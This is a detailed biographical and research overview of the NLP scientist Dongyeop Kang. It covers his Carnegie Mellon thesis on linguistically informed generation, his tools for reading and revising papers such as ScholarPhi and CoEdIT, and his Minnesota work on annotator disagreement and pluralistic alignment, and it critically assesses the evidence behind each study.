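# Dongyeop Kang: career and research from Carnegie Mellon to the Minnesota NLP group

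## From KAIST to a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, up to 2020

Dongyeop Kang is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds systems to analyse or produce human language. He has been an assistant professor of computer science and engineering at the University of Minnesota since 2021, after a postdoctoral year at Berkeley, and he founded the department's first NLP group. According to the University of Minnesota's *Dongyeop Kang Earns McKnight Land-Grant Professorship* (2026), his group designs AI to support expert reasoning without replacing it. In his biography, Kang describes the focus as "cognitively aligning human and machine thinking". He began with a narrower question in his doctorate, where he studied what a computer needs, beyond the words themselves, to write as a person would.

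### Korea, the internships and Eduard Hovy

Kang took his bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at KAIST (the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology), finishing in 2010. The early papers that Kang (2023) lists in his curriculum vitae are mostly on data mining and have little to do with linguistics, including a way to analyse search-engine logs, a topic model, and a method for splitting logistic regression across machines. He was a researcher at the KAIST Institute in Daejeon from 2012 to 2014, then for a year at Naver Labs, which belongs to the Korean search company Naver. Both jobs counted as alternative military service. He also spent summers at IBM and Oracle.

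In 2015 he moved to the Language Technologies Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where Eduard Hovy became his adviser. Kang said in the University of Minnesota's *Meet the Faculty* (2023) that he arrived with an interest in machine learning and settled on language because it was the one area he could not easily "solve". In the acknowledgments of his dissertation, *Linguistically Informed Language Generation* (2020), he admits that he saw language as mere test data for fancy algorithms until Hovy taught him to ask why people communicate at all. His favourite piece of Hovy's advice was "deep thinking, not only deep learning".

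The design of the thesis supports the praise in its acknowledgments. In 1987 Hovy built PAULINE, a program that varied its wording according to goals such as formality or timidity, and Kang presents his own framework as a broader successor to it.

Several grants helped pay for his training: an ILJU Foundation doctoral scholarship (2011), a Carnegie Mellon Presidential Fellowship (2016) and a research fellowship from the Allen Institute for AI, or AI2 (2018). He spent the summer of 2016 at Microsoft Research, where his mentors were Patrick Pantel and Michael Gamon. With them he wrote a paper on detecting what an email's sender is asking the reader to do. Tushar Khot, Ashish Sabharwal and Peter Clark mentored him at AI2 in the summer of 2017, and Y-Lan Boureau and Jason Weston at Facebook AI Research in the summer of 2018. Weston later sat on his thesis committee with Jeffrey Bigham and Alan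 W Black of Carnegie Mellon and Dan Jurafsky of Stanford. Hovy chaired the committee.

### What the thesis thought was missing

Natural language generation (NLG) is the part of NLP that deals with producing text. By 2020 neural networks could write grammatical English, but Kang opened his thesis with three small demonstrations that grammatical text was not enough.

Kang compared two invented tweets congratulating Donald Trump on a great year, one from Hillary Clinton and one from a man called Bob. A leading program for comparing sentences gave them a similarity score of 0.908, near the maximum, though a reader takes the first as sarcasm and the second as admiration. He then gave the prompt "Every natural text is written in some style" to GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator of 2019, and compared its paragraph with one written by a person. The machine's paragraph drifted from style to dictionaries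 to a definition of text, yet it scored better on the automatic measures, including perplexity, which was 30.1 for the machine and 73.8 for the person. Perplexity rises as a text becomes less probable under a language model. One pair of paragraphs is weak evidence, and a language model will naturally rate text from a similar model as probable, but the comparison does support the narrower point that these scores miss whether a text has a line of argument. In another example, a neural reasoning program, given that A is B and B is C, rejected "A is C" with 93% confidence.

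Kang organised what was missing using the linguist Michael Halliday's Systemic Functional Linguistics, which holds that language serves three functions at once. The ideational function lets people talk about the world, the textual function makes the message coherent, and the interpersonal function manages the relationship between speaker and listener. Kang picked one computable "facet" for each: knowledge (what to say), structure (how to order it) and style (who is speaking to whom).

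His example is a conversation about dinner in which someone tells Bob that she skipped lunch. If she is his partner, Bob simply offers a choice of "Korean, Japanese, or American". If she is his supervisor, he sympathises, asks whether she has a particular restaurant in mind, describes the sushi and offers a lift. The relationship changes both the amount of information and the order of the conversation. Kang therefore proposed, but did not build, an architecture in which decisions about style could send the system back to revise its choices about content. The thesis studies each facet separately, almost entirely in English, and he states that it does not empirically test the combination.

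### Knowledge: teaching a model what "not" does

Kang worked largely on textual entailment for the knowledge facet. In this reading task, a system must decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The task is linked to generation indirectly, because a question-answering system can combine a question with a candidate answer and check whether known facts entail the resulting statement.

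Kang, Khot and colleagues (2018) began *AdvEntuRe* with an error by a strong neural model, which judged that "The dog did not eat all of the chickens" entails "The dog ate all of the chickens". They blamed much of this on the training data. The main dataset, SNLI, consists of 570,000 sentence pairs with annotations, which are labels added by people (here "entails", "contradicts" or "neutral"). Crowd workers had written many of the sentences specifically for the dataset, with little linguistic variety, and models learned the repetitive patterns.

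The team's remedy was to generate more examples from rules. Each rule rewrites a sentence and fixes the label in advance. WordNet, a hand-built database of word relations, lists a car as a kind of vehicle, so "A man is driving the car" yields "A man is driving the vehicle" with the label "entails". The team drew further rules from 24,273 paraphrase pairs and 12,508 patterns in an existing entailment dataset, and wrote one by hand that adds "not" to a sentence and labels the pair a contradiction. Pairs that differ by one word are easy, so the team also made harder ones by chaining the steps. If a premise entails a hypothesis, and the hypothesis entails its rewritten version, then the premise must entail the rewritten version too.

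The team also created examples by using neural networks to generate new hypotheses. They trained these networks against the entailment model to produce sentences that the model got wrong.

The rules helped most where data was scarce. With 1% of SNLI, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 60.5%, but with the full dataset it barely changed, from 84.5% to 84.4%. On SciTail, a smaller dataset of 27,000 pairs built from science questions, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.0% even with all the data. The negation rule alone raised accuracy on SNLI test pairs containing a negation from 76.6% to 82.7%, but there were only 201 such pairs, so the gain amounts to about a dozen more correct answers.

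Training the networks against each other helped less than the paper's title suggests. On SNLI, rules alone beat rules plus the neural generator at every data size Kang and colleagues tried. But the rules ignored context. One changed a dirt-bike rider who "catches some air" to one who "catches some atmosphere" and labelled the change an entailment.

### Structure: two bots and five films

A conversation needs a plan that runs over several turns, and people often ask questions before they give advice. In *Recommendation as a Communication Game*, Kang, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2019) built a film recommendation game around this habit. The seeker receives five films that a real user had watched. The expert receives five candidates and doesn't know which one resembles the seeker's set. The two chat, and the seeker accepts or refuses each film the expert recommends. The game ends once the expert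 has named the right one. The team used MovieLens, a public collection of 27 million film ratings, to measure resemblance, and had 1,034 online workers play 9,125 games.

They then trained a bot to play the expert. In the first stage it imitated people at writing the next line, picking the right film and deciding whether to talk or recommend. A weighted sum combined its errors on these jobs:

L = α · L(generate) + β · L(predict) + (1 − α − β) · L(decide)

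Imitation training did not reward the expert bot for winning, so the second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. The expert talked to a seeker bot, which replied with human lines retrieved from similar moments in earlier games. The expert earned a reward for a correct recommendation, which halved with each turn of delay, and nothing for a wrong one, which lowered its average. Only the expert learned from this "bot-play".

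| Expert | Seeker | Games won | Turns to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Bot | 30.9% | 1.4 |
| After bot-play | Bot | 48.6% | 3.2 |
| Imitation only | Human | 55.0% | 2.1 |
| After bot-play | Human | 68.5% | 3.1 |
| Human | Human | 95.0% | 8.5 |

The gain against the seeker bot is 17.7 points by these figures, though the paper's text gives 27.7. The last column shows that the bot took longer even though the reward favoured speed, which suggests it had learned to use a few more exchanges to do better. The results with people rest on less data, because Kang and colleagues drew only 20 film sets for those games. Human partners also found the improved bot no more engaging than the old one (2.0 out of 5 for both, against 4.2 for a human expert). The expert always had just five films to choose from, far fewer than in a real catalogue. *Self-Supervised Bot Play for Conversational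 Recommendation with Justifications* (2021) adapts bot-play to any field that has written reviews, with bots that justify their suggestions and respond to feedback on particular features.

### PeerRead

Kang also classed a dataset of peer reviews as work on structure, though it became useful for other reasons. Reviewers comment on several aspects of a scientific paper, such as clarity and originality, and he wanted systems that could plan text aspect by aspect. Few researchers could study reviews, because conference organisers and journal editors kept them private. In *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018) released what they describe as the first public collection for research: 14,784 paper drafts with accept or reject decisions, and 10,770 expert reviews covering about 3,000 of the papers.

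In one experiment, the team trained simple classifiers to predict a paper's acceptance from features such as its title length, the number of equations and the words in its abstract. On submissions to ICLR 2017, a machine-learning conference, the best classifier was right 65.3% of the time, against 57.6% for always guessing the more common outcome. The figures were 75.7% and 68.9% for language-processing preprints, and 92.6% and 92.1% for general AI preprints. Removing the feature that recorded whether a paper had an appendix lowered accuracy on the ICLR papers by 5.4 percentage points. These results don't measure scientific quality, which the team says its models could not assess. The features may reflect careful work or whatever sways reviewers.

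The sample is also lopsided:

- Most of the papers (11,778) are preprints with no reviews. The team inferred 8,887 "probably rejected" labels from submission dates and the absence of a matching publication, so some of those papers may never have gone to the conferences in question.
- The 2,420 papers from the NIPS conference supply 9,152 of the reviews, and every one of those papers was accepted.
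- For ACL 2017, a computational linguistics conference, authors and reviewers chose whether to take part, which yielded 275 reviews, probably better than average ones.

In that last group, reviewers' overall recommendations correlated at 0.59 with their scores for substance, meaning the amount of work, and at 0.01 with their scores for soundness. Because so few reviews were volunteered, this is more a reason for further study than an established fact about peer review. Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2022) later wrote in *NLPeer* that the field still lacked clearly licensed data from several disciplines, and they assembled more than 5,000 papers and 11,000 reviews from five venues to fill the gap.

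### Style: why one change brings another

Kang found style the hardest facet to define. To study it, he first needed different people to say the same thing. In a pilot for *(Male, Bachelor) and (Female, Ph.D) have different connotations*, Kang, Gangal and Hovy (2019) found that people asked to rewrite a sentence mostly copied it, while people shown only pictures strayed from the original meaning. Showing five pictures in sequence, each with a few keywords, best balanced variety in wording with faithfulness to the original meaning. The 501 workers who then used this set-up had stated their gender, age, education, politics and other traits, and they wrote the 41,550 sentences of the PASTEL dataset.

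A model trained on these parallel sentences to rewrite text in the style of a given kind of writer beat earlier methods that had no parallel text. But copying the source sentence unchanged scored higher than the model on two of the five similarity measures. The words that best predicted a writer's traits included "food" and "love", so Kang and colleagues doubted the common assumption that style can be modeled separately from content.

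Styles also turned out to be hard to separate from each other. Kang and Hovy (2019) built xSLUE, a benchmark of 15 styles and 23 classification tasks, and described it in *Style is NOT a single variable*, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2021. Most of the data came from other researchers, but Kang and Hovy added 500 texts labelled for all the styles at once. Five workers labelled each text, and the majority decided. The workers agreed well on sentiment (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and politeness (0.75), but poorly on political view (0.32) and metaphor (0.29). A single model trained on all the styles averaged 65.9 on the original test sets (F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms), 1.7 points above the same model trained one style at a time. Its average fell to 40.7 on the new texts.

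Take the request "Could you please check this again?" Remove the politeness and "Check this again" also sounds less formal and rather more annoyed. Kang and Hovy put numbers on this sort of side effect. They steered GPT-2 with their classifiers, using the relation

P(x | s₁, s₂) ∝ P(x) · P(s₁ | x) · P(s₂ | x)

where x is a text and s₁ and s₂ are the wanted styles. The generator thus prefers text that is both probable English and likely to carry both labels. People then rated from 1 to 5 how well the output fitted the styles requested. Positive and polite text scored 3.11, and switching to positive and impolite brought that down to 2.45. For negative text the same switch raised the score, from 2.52 to 2.89. Classifier predictions on a million tweets showed a matching pattern, with politeness going along with positive sentiment and rudeness with negative.

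Kang and Hovy called the problem "style drift". They also warned that their correlations came from imperfect classifiers and did not establish causes. The politeness classifier, for example, had been trained on requests from programming forums, and text generated with it was full of software jargon. *Meta-Tuning LLMs to Leverage Lexical Knowledge for Generalizable Language Style Understanding* (2023) reuses ten of the benchmark's styles to test newer systems.

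### The thesis after large language models

Large language models (LLMs) have since superseded all of these systems. An LLM is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then usually tuned to follow instructions. It can handle the sentence about the chickens, keep several paragraphs on one subject and rewrite an email to be formal or blunt on request. Kang told the University of Minnesota in 2023 that his doctoral work had aimed at coherent, logical and socially aware output "similar to what ChatGPT does today".

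The thesis had called explicit work on the facets "absolutely required" for human-like generation, but LLMs achieved it mostly through general training on far more text, with no separate modules for knowledge, structure and style. It seems fair to say that Kang was right about what good text needs and wrong only about how to supply it.

The interpersonal facet remains the most open problem. A user can ask an LLM for a polite reply, but it is harder for the model to infer, unprompted, what a particular listener needs. In the same 2023 interview, Kang complained that such models compress billions of people's opinions into one answer and adapt poorly to their audience, such as a child. The xSLUE study also left open which styles cause changes in other styles and which only occur together in the data.

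## Berkeley and the first Minnesota years: tools for reading and writing, 2020–2023

Kang spent 2020–21 at the University of California, Berkeley, as a postdoctoral scholar with Marti Hearst, a specialist in search and reading interfaces. According to his curriculum vitae, his invited talk in November 2020 was still "Linguistically Informed Language Generation", the title of his thesis, but by February 2021 it was "Toward Human-centric Language Generation Systems". He gave the new talk at the University of Minnesota a month later, while looking for a job. In his abstract for the university's *Colloquium* listing, he repeated a criticism from his thesis, that language models wrote incoherent or socially inappropriate text, and added that the systems lacked interaction with real users.

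Kang told the University of Minnesota in 2023 that his postdoctoral work was about making AI more aware of people and more collaborative. Such a system might find a definition for someone reading a difficult paper, or point out an inconsistency to someone writing one.

### Definitions where the reader needs them

The main result of the Berkeley year was ScholarPhi, a tool for reading scientific papers. Kang built it with Hearst and Andrew Head at Berkeley, Kyle Lo of AI2, Daniel Weld of AI2 and the University of Washington, and others. For *Augmenting Scientific Papers with Just-in-Time, Position-Sensitive Definitions of Terms and Symbols*, Head, Lo and colleagues (2020) first watched nine people read a technical text of their choice. Eight found some terms confusing, and many put off looking for an explanation because the search would break their concentration. Much of the trouble came from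 "nonce words", the linguists' term for words coined for one occasion. A paper can contain hundreds of them, including symbols, abbreviations and the names authors give their own methods. They aren't in dictionaries, but the paper usually defines them somewhere.

In ScholarPhi the paper looks almost normal, with a faint dotted line under each term defined elsewhere. Clicking a term opens a small box with the definition and a link to the page it came from. Authors often reuse symbols, so the box shows the latest definition before the point where the reader clicked. If k belongs to a statistical model on page 2 and means a number of clusters on page 8, the reader sees the right definition in each place. Clicking a formula labels all its symbols at once. A "declutter" mode fades every sentence that does not contain the chosen term, and a glossary at the front lists all the defined terms.

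To do this, the program must locate each symbol on the page. The team worked from TeX, the typesetting code many computer scientists use to write papers. The program gives each symbol its own colour in the code, produces a coloured PDF and compares it with the original to find the coloured pixels. It also identifies the structure of formulas, so a reader can click a compound symbol and then its subscript. On 12 recent papers, it found 88% of the symbols, and 96% of those it marked were correct.

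Finding out what the symbols mean went much worse. Kang was first author of the paper on this part of the work, *Document-Level Definition Detection in Scholarly Documents* (2020), which introduced a detector called HEDDEx. The detector combined a neural network with grammatical features and filtering rules, and beat the best earlier system by 12.7 F1 points on individual sentences and 14.4 on whole papers. But HEDDEx's training data had contained no TeX symbols, and when Head and colleagues ran it on the paper they had picked for their user study, only 24% of the definitions it returned were right, and it found just 6% of those it should have.

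The team therefore extracted the definitions for the study by hand, so the results show how well the interface works when the definitions are good. Twenty-seven people, most of them doctoral students, answered three questions about a well-known language-processing paper. Each person used a plain PDF reader for one question, the declutter mode alone for another and the full ScholarPhi for the third, in rotating order. With ScholarPhi, people answered each question an average of 45 seconds faster than with the plain reader, within a four-minute limit, and looked at 25 percentage points less of the paper. On a five-point scale, they also rated the answers 1.7 points easier to find and their confidence in them 0.8 points higher.

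They did not answer correctly more often. With ScholarPhi, people did better on two of the questions, but almost all got the third wrong, which asked for every meaning of the symbol T. The paper never defines some of those meanings, so the tool's list left them out, and readers assumed the list was complete. Only nine people answered that question with ScholarPhi, but the result is a fairly serious warning for a tool of this kind, because readers made the mistake even with definitions written by hand. Readers still liked the tool. In 15 to 20 minutes of free reading, all but one used at least one feature, and 24 of the 27 expected to use the symbol definitions "often" or "always".

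### From prototype to Semantic Reader

ScholarPhi became part of a larger effort to add a better reader to Semantic Scholar, AI2's free search engine for research papers. *The Semantic Reader Project* (Lo, Chang and colleagues, 2023) described ten prototypes, which the team had tested with more than 300 people in all. The public reader had about 10,000 weekly users in February 2023. It already showed a summary card when someone clicked a citation, and the team planned to add features from the prototypes as they matured.

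It is less clear how much of ScholarPhi those users had. Kang told the University of Minnesota in April 2023 that his reading system was "already plugged into Semantic Scholar" and could help define terms. A month earlier, Lo and colleagues had been more cautious, giving ScholarPhi's definition finding as an example of the gap between a prototype and a finished product. They planned to test whether LLMs could close that gap. They also reported on Paper Plain, a prototype for medical papers that offered both definitions and plain-language summaries of passages. Its readers used the summaries more, which suggests that people sometimes prefer to avoid technical terms rather than have them defined.

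### A new group at Minnesota

Kang chose Minnesota partly because he saw possible collaborators there in robotics, data mining and human-computer interaction. The university had no NLP group for him to join when he arrived in 2021. He told the university in 2026 that his ideas had then been "nowhere near the mainstream" of the field. He found it hard to convince other AI researchers that human-centred work mattered and involved more than making models bigger. The problems also needed people from several disciplines. He described building the lab and training its first students as "genuinely hard", and had planned for the work to take ten years.

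In the abstract for his November 2021 talk at the University of Minnesota's *Robotics Colloquium*, Kang criticised the usual routine of annotation, training and evaluation. He argued that crowd workers produce repetitive data, as he had found with textual entailment, and that the finished systems give real users little control. By March 2022, according to ISI's *Seminars and Events*, his research included interactive systems to help scholars read and write papers. At the end of 2023 he had eight doctoral students, three of them jointly supervised.

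### Why writers change things

Kang worked on the writing tools with Vipul Raheja and Dhruv Kumar, researchers at Grammarly, which makes a writing assistant. Wanyu Du of the University of Virginia joined them as a Grammarly intern. Zae Myung Kim, who was at Grenoble at first, later became one of Kang's doctoral students at Minnesota.

Earlier revision systems mostly tried to turn an original sentence into its final version in one step. People tend to revise in passes, because they cannot attend to grammar, argument and tone all at once. Du, Raheja and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text*, collected 31,631 revisions of Wikipedia articles, Wikinews stories and abstracts of scientific preprints, and called the dataset IteraTeR. They compared each saved version with the next and gave every edit one intention:

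| Intention | Purpose | Example | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Fix grammatical errors | "markt" becomes "market" | 23.4% |
| Coherence | Link ideas logically | Two sentences become one, joined by "therefore" | 9.8% |
| Clarity | Make text more concise, formal or readable | "made the paper better than before" becomes "improved the paper" | 39.9% |
| Style | Express the writer's preferences, such as tone | "awfully" in "Everything was awfully rotten" | 3.2% |
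| Meaning-changed | Add or update information | An accuracy figure changes from 78% to 83% | 22.3% |
| Other | None of the above | A stray citation mark | 1.4% |

One preprint abstract in the dataset describes a method for annotating comments. In the first revision, its authors changed "annotation process" to "annotation approach" (clarity) and added that they had so far applied the method to Brazilian Portuguese (meaning-changed). In the second, they replaced "which achieved high inter-annotator agreement" with "and achieved" (coherence). In the third, they deleted the comma before that "and" (fluency). Comparing only the first and last versions would have shown the changes but not their order.

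The shares in the table come from 4,018 edits that people labelled by hand. A classifier then labelled the full set of 197,000. Agreement among the human annotators was only 0.36 out of 1, rising to 0.50 after linguists relabelled the cases without a majority. In 312 of the 393 edits labelled "coherence", at least one of the three annotators had chosen another label, most often "clarity". The classifier did worst on style, with an F1 score of 13 out of 100, so its labels for that category are unreliable.

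Adding the labels to the training data generally helped models imitate human revisions, though the gains were small. On an average of three automatic measures, the best model scored 67.2, while copying the input unchanged scored 66.3. Leaving aside edits that changed the meaning, people judging 30 documents preferred the human revision 83% of the time and the model's 7%. The models also made more rounds of changes than the writers, who averaged 1.6. The best model averaged 2.6, and another kept editing until it reached the limit of ten.

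### Letting a person choose

*Read, Revise, Repeat* (Du, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that lets a person keep a model's good edits and reject its bad ones. One classifier decides whether a sentence needs editing, a second picks the intention of the edit, and a language model rewrites the sentence to match. The user sees each suggestion with its intention and accepts or rejects it. The system then applies the accepted edits and repeats the process on the new version, for up to three rounds.

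Three linguists tried the system on 30 documents. In a separate session, they judged edits from the documents' real revision histories, without knowing which edits came from people. They accepted 49% of the system's edits and 52% of the human edits in the first round, 67% and 62% in the second, and 57% and 70% in the third. The team blamed the system's drop in the third round on its training, because the models had learned from human drafts but were now editing their own output. The system was surprisingly weak on grammar, where the linguists accepted 45% of its edits, compared with 82% of the human ones.

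Three other judges then compared the finished abstracts with the versions human authors had produced. Scores ran from 0 to 1, depending on whether the judges thought the new version was better. Abstracts revised by a person and the system together scored 0.68, and those revised by the system alone scored 0.28. The joint version also needed fewer edits (148 against 175). The results are encouraging for the basic idea, but the test covered only ten abstracts, and the judges were computer scientists who spoke English as a second language.

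The linguists rated their satisfaction with the system at 2.3 out of 5 and their desire to use it again at 2.7, partly because it displayed edits clumsily. One said it might save a third of the time on a familiar topic but very little on an unfamiliar one. The linguists were revising strangers' texts and could not rewrite suggestions that were nearly right.

In his 2026 research statement, *AI as Thinking Partners*, Kang writes that joint editing "consistently outperforms either working alone", citing this study and two others. The 2022 study offers only weak evidence that joint editing outperforms people working alone, because its human versions came from old revision histories and nobody compared the same person with and without the system. Revision histories also record only the versions that authors chose to save. *ScholaWrite* (2025) later addressed this gap by recording whole writing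 projects.

### CoEdIT

In *Improving Iterative Text Revision by Learning Where to Edit* (2022), Kim and the same group enlarged IteraTeR with examples from related tasks such as grammar correction. *CoEdIT* (Raheja, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) then turned the edit intentions into plain instructions, so that writers could state what they wanted. A training example might pair the instruction "Write this more formally" and the sentence "omg i love that song im listening to it right now" with a formal version of that sentence. The team used about 82,000 such pairs, covering grammar, coherence, simplification, paraphrasing, formality and neutral wording. They left out edits that add or correct facts.

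They used the pairs to fine-tune (that is, further train) three sizes of FLAN-T5, a Google language model that already followed instructions. The table gives average scores on the editing benchmarks, without paraphrasing:

| System | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Input copied unchanged | – | 27.6 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Not given | 36.9 |
| GPT-3, editing version | 175 billion | 41.8 |
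| InstructGPT, shown four examples | 175 billion | 45.1 |
| CoEdIT-L | 770 million | 49.8 |
| CoEdIT-XL | 3 billion | 51.4 |
| CoEdIT-XXL | 11 billion | 51.5 |

Model size mattered less than the instructions. The largest CoEdIT model had 14 times as many parameters as the smallest but scored only 1.7 points higher. When the team shuffled the instructions during training, so that a request for formality might accompany a grammar correction, the 3-billion-parameter model's success at changing formality fell from 98% to 49%.

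The comparison favoured CoEdIT in that several of the tests came from the same collections as its training data, and its lead was largest on those tests. For example, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 80.5 on joining sentences coherently, while GPT-3's editing version scored 54.0. ChatGPT beat CoEdIT by 45.9 to 42.2 on a simplification test from outside CoEdIT's training collections.

Language experts also compared the 3-billion-parameter CoEdIT model with GPT-3's editing version on 50 inputs, without knowing which was which. They preferred CoEdIT for 64% of the inputs and GPT-3 for 10%, and rejected both for 22%. When instructions combined several tasks, such as simplifying and paraphrasing, a specially trained version of CoEdIT led only narrowly, 38% to 34%. CoEdIT was a very good sentence editor for its size by the standards of early 2023, but Raheja and colleagues had not shown that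 it worked on longer texts.

General-purpose LLMs have since removed most of the need for such a model. They can revise a whole document, follow several instructions at once, and correct facts as well as wording, without special training in editing. CoEdIT's remaining advantage is that it is small and open, so people can run it on their own computers with little computing power.

The IteraTeR corpus has stayed in use longer than the models. *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation* (2026) still uses the corpus and its categories. But researchers have not agreed on one set of categories for revision intentions. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey, found many overlapping sets with patchy examples, which makes them hard to compare.

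### Awards, gifts and workshops

*Read, Revise, Repeat* won the best paper award at In2Writing, a workshop on intelligent writing assistants at the 2022 ACL conference. It was Kang's only prize from these years for a specific piece of research. Because he was one of the workshop's organisers, the award is weaker evidence of outside recognition than a prize from an unconnected venue would be.

Three companies gave Kang faculty or research awards. He lists grants of $100,000 from Sony (the Research Faculty Innovation Award, 2022) and $175,000 from Cisco (2023), and a gift of $15,000 a year from 3M (the Non-Tenured Faculty Award, 2022 and 2023).

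Kang's funding also included research gifts of $140,000 from Grammarly in 2022 and $85,000 from Accenture in 2023. His online biography lists a "Grammarly Research Gift Award" among his honours, but his curriculum vitae lists the Grammarly money only under funding. Grammarly employees also co-wrote the revision papers, and the company's linguists labelled edits and tested the system.

Kang helped start two workshop series in the same period. CtrlGen, first held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, covered ways to control the language and images that generative models produce, a topic close to his thesis work on structure and style. In2Writing began at ACL in 2022 and was held at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, in 2023 and 2024. It brought together people who build language models and people who study how writers use them.

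## Human disagreement, machine judgment and pluralistic alignment, 2022–2026

While his group was building tools for writers, Kang was also studying disagreement in the data behind such tools. In April 2023 he told the University of Minnesota that AI models "treat disagreeing thoughts as outliers and filter them out". He wanted a system that learns a distribution of opinions, and he hoped it would run on top of search engines and chatbots.

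Dataset builders filter out much of the disagreement among annotators before training. If three of five people judge a social media post offensive, the builders usually keep only the majority label, so the dataset records "offensive", as it would if all five had agreed. A model trained on that label cannot learn that two of the five disagreed. Kang had followed this practice in xSLUE, his benchmark of writing styles.

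### Three kinds of pluralism

Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour fit what people want or value. Pluralistic alignment aims to represent people's differing values and opinions instead of one average. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three forms of it, which the example of the post can illustrate:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers. It would explain why some people find the post offensive and others do not. (The "Overton window" is the range of opinions that a society accepts in public debate.)
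- A steerably pluralistic model can reflect a particular perspective on request, such as that of the two people who were not offended.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If those five people were typical, it would answer "offensive" about 60% of the time.

A model can have one of these properties without the others, and they suit different uses. Answering "offensive" 60% of the time would help a researcher simulate a survey, but someone deciding whether to publish the post needs to hear both sets of reasons. Sorensen and colleagues also point to evidence that standard alignment methods may make models less distributionally pluralistic.

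### Predicting when people will disagree

Kang's first study of the problem came a year before those definitions. Ruyuan Wan of Notre Dame and Jaehyung Kim of KAIST worked on it in his lab. Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, tried to predict how far annotators would disagree about a text x, which they measured as

d(x) = 1 − max r_k(x)

where r_k(x) is the share of annotators who chose label k. A unanimous vote scores 0, and a 3–2 split scores 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

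For one item in their data, five annotators estimated how many people would agree with the statement "It's okay to have abortion". Three chose "controversial", one chose "common belief" and one chose "people occasionally think this". The majority label omits the two dissenting answers. The score of 0.4 includes them but doesn't show that they differed from the majority in opposite directions.

The team trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to predict the score on five datasets: offensive posts, social norms, ethical dilemmas, the sentiment of Yelp reviews, and polite requests. Using only the text, the model achieved F1 scores ranging from 66.0 on offensive posts down to 11.8 on the reviews. Two of the datasets also included annotators' details, such as age, race and gender, which the team added to the input. They gave the model the details of either everyone who had labelled a text or one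 annotator at a time.

| Input | Offensive posts: F1 | Squared error | Social norms: F1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 66.0 | 0.086 | 52.3 | 0.056 |
| Text and all its annotators | 64.6 | 0.087 | 16.9 | 0.073 |
| Text and one annotator | 85.6 | 0.033 | 50.7 | 0.009 |
| Demographics only | 32.3 | 0.172 | 14.0 | 0.134 |

The results in the table only partly support Wan and colleagues' conclusion that demographics improve the predictions. Listing the whole group's demographics made the predictions slightly worse for offensive posts and much worse for social norms. Adding one annotator's demographics at a time reduced the error on both datasets but raised F1 on only one. That set-up also repeats each text once per annotator, which the team acknowledges may explain some of the gain. The repetition may well explain most of it, because one person's age and race reveal little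 about how the others voted.

The team then asked whether disagreement over a text came from the text itself or from who happened to label it. They paired 600 texts from each dataset with 140 invented annotators, one for each combination of four genders, seven ethnicities and five age ranges. If the predicted disagreement stays the same whoever the annotator is, the text is probably the cause. The sentence "It is understandable to want to spend holidays with family" had a disagreement score of 0.5 in the original data, but the model's average prediction across the invented annotators was 0.04.

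It's a clever test, but the model had little data on most of these invented people. White annotators made up 82% of the pool for offensive posts and 89% for social norms. The more practical proposal is to use the predictions to spend an annotation budget better, assigning one or two annotators to a text nobody is likely to dispute and five or more to a divisive one.

### Asking a model for many opinions

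Hiring enough people to cover every view is expensive. LLMs are trained on writing by people with very different values, so Kang's group tried to get the views from a model instead. Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave models a debatable statement and asked for as many different opinions on it as possible. Their study, *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*, covers models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, as well as Llama 3 and Mixtral. Shirley Anugrah Hayati was its first author, and it appeared at EMNLP in 2024.

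The prompt asked for a stance, a reason and a few "criteria", which are words such as "teamwork" or "creativity" that name the values behind the opinion. Asking for criteria made the weaker models' reasons more varied but did little for GPT-4. On social norms, GPT-3's diversity score (the average distance in meaning between its reasons) rose from 0.19 to 0.27, while GPT-4's rose only from 0.388 to 0.392. When the prompt contained no worked example, asking for criteria made GPT-4's reasons less varied.

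Hayati and colleagues next kept asking GPT-4 for more opinions, up to 20 per statement, and counted the distinct groups of criteria. For social norms the count typically levelled off at seven or eight on each side. For labelling hate speech it was four or five, which the team took as a sign that the task is less subjective. Crowd workers then wrote opinions on 167 of the statements:

| Statements | Stance | Groups of criteria, people | Groups of criteria, GPT-4 |
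|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Agree | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| Social norms | Disagree | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Online debates | Agree | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Online debates | Disagree | 11.0 | 8.3 |

The paper's abstract calls GPT-4 "on par" with people, though people lead in every row. The human figures evidently pool several workers, because one person usually produced fewer groups than GPT-4, while two together tended to match or beat it.

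The count may also overstate the range of GPT-4's opinions. Against the statement "It's good to be a hard worker", it gave three objections: burnout and stress, lost family time and health, and lost peace of mind. These came with nine criteria but amount to nearly the same argument, that overwork is bad for you. A human writer also mentioned burnout, then added that working smart can beat working hard and that the value of hard work depends on the context. The count also relied on GPT-4 for both sides, since it extracted the criteria from people's opinions and sorted all the criteria into groups. Two annotators who checked a sample accepted about 81% of its groups.

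The study therefore offers moderate evidence that GPT-4 could be Overton pluralistic when prompted to be. It did not test distributional pluralism, because the team did not compare the opinions with survey data, and the crowd workers were disproportionately white and educated to bachelor's level.

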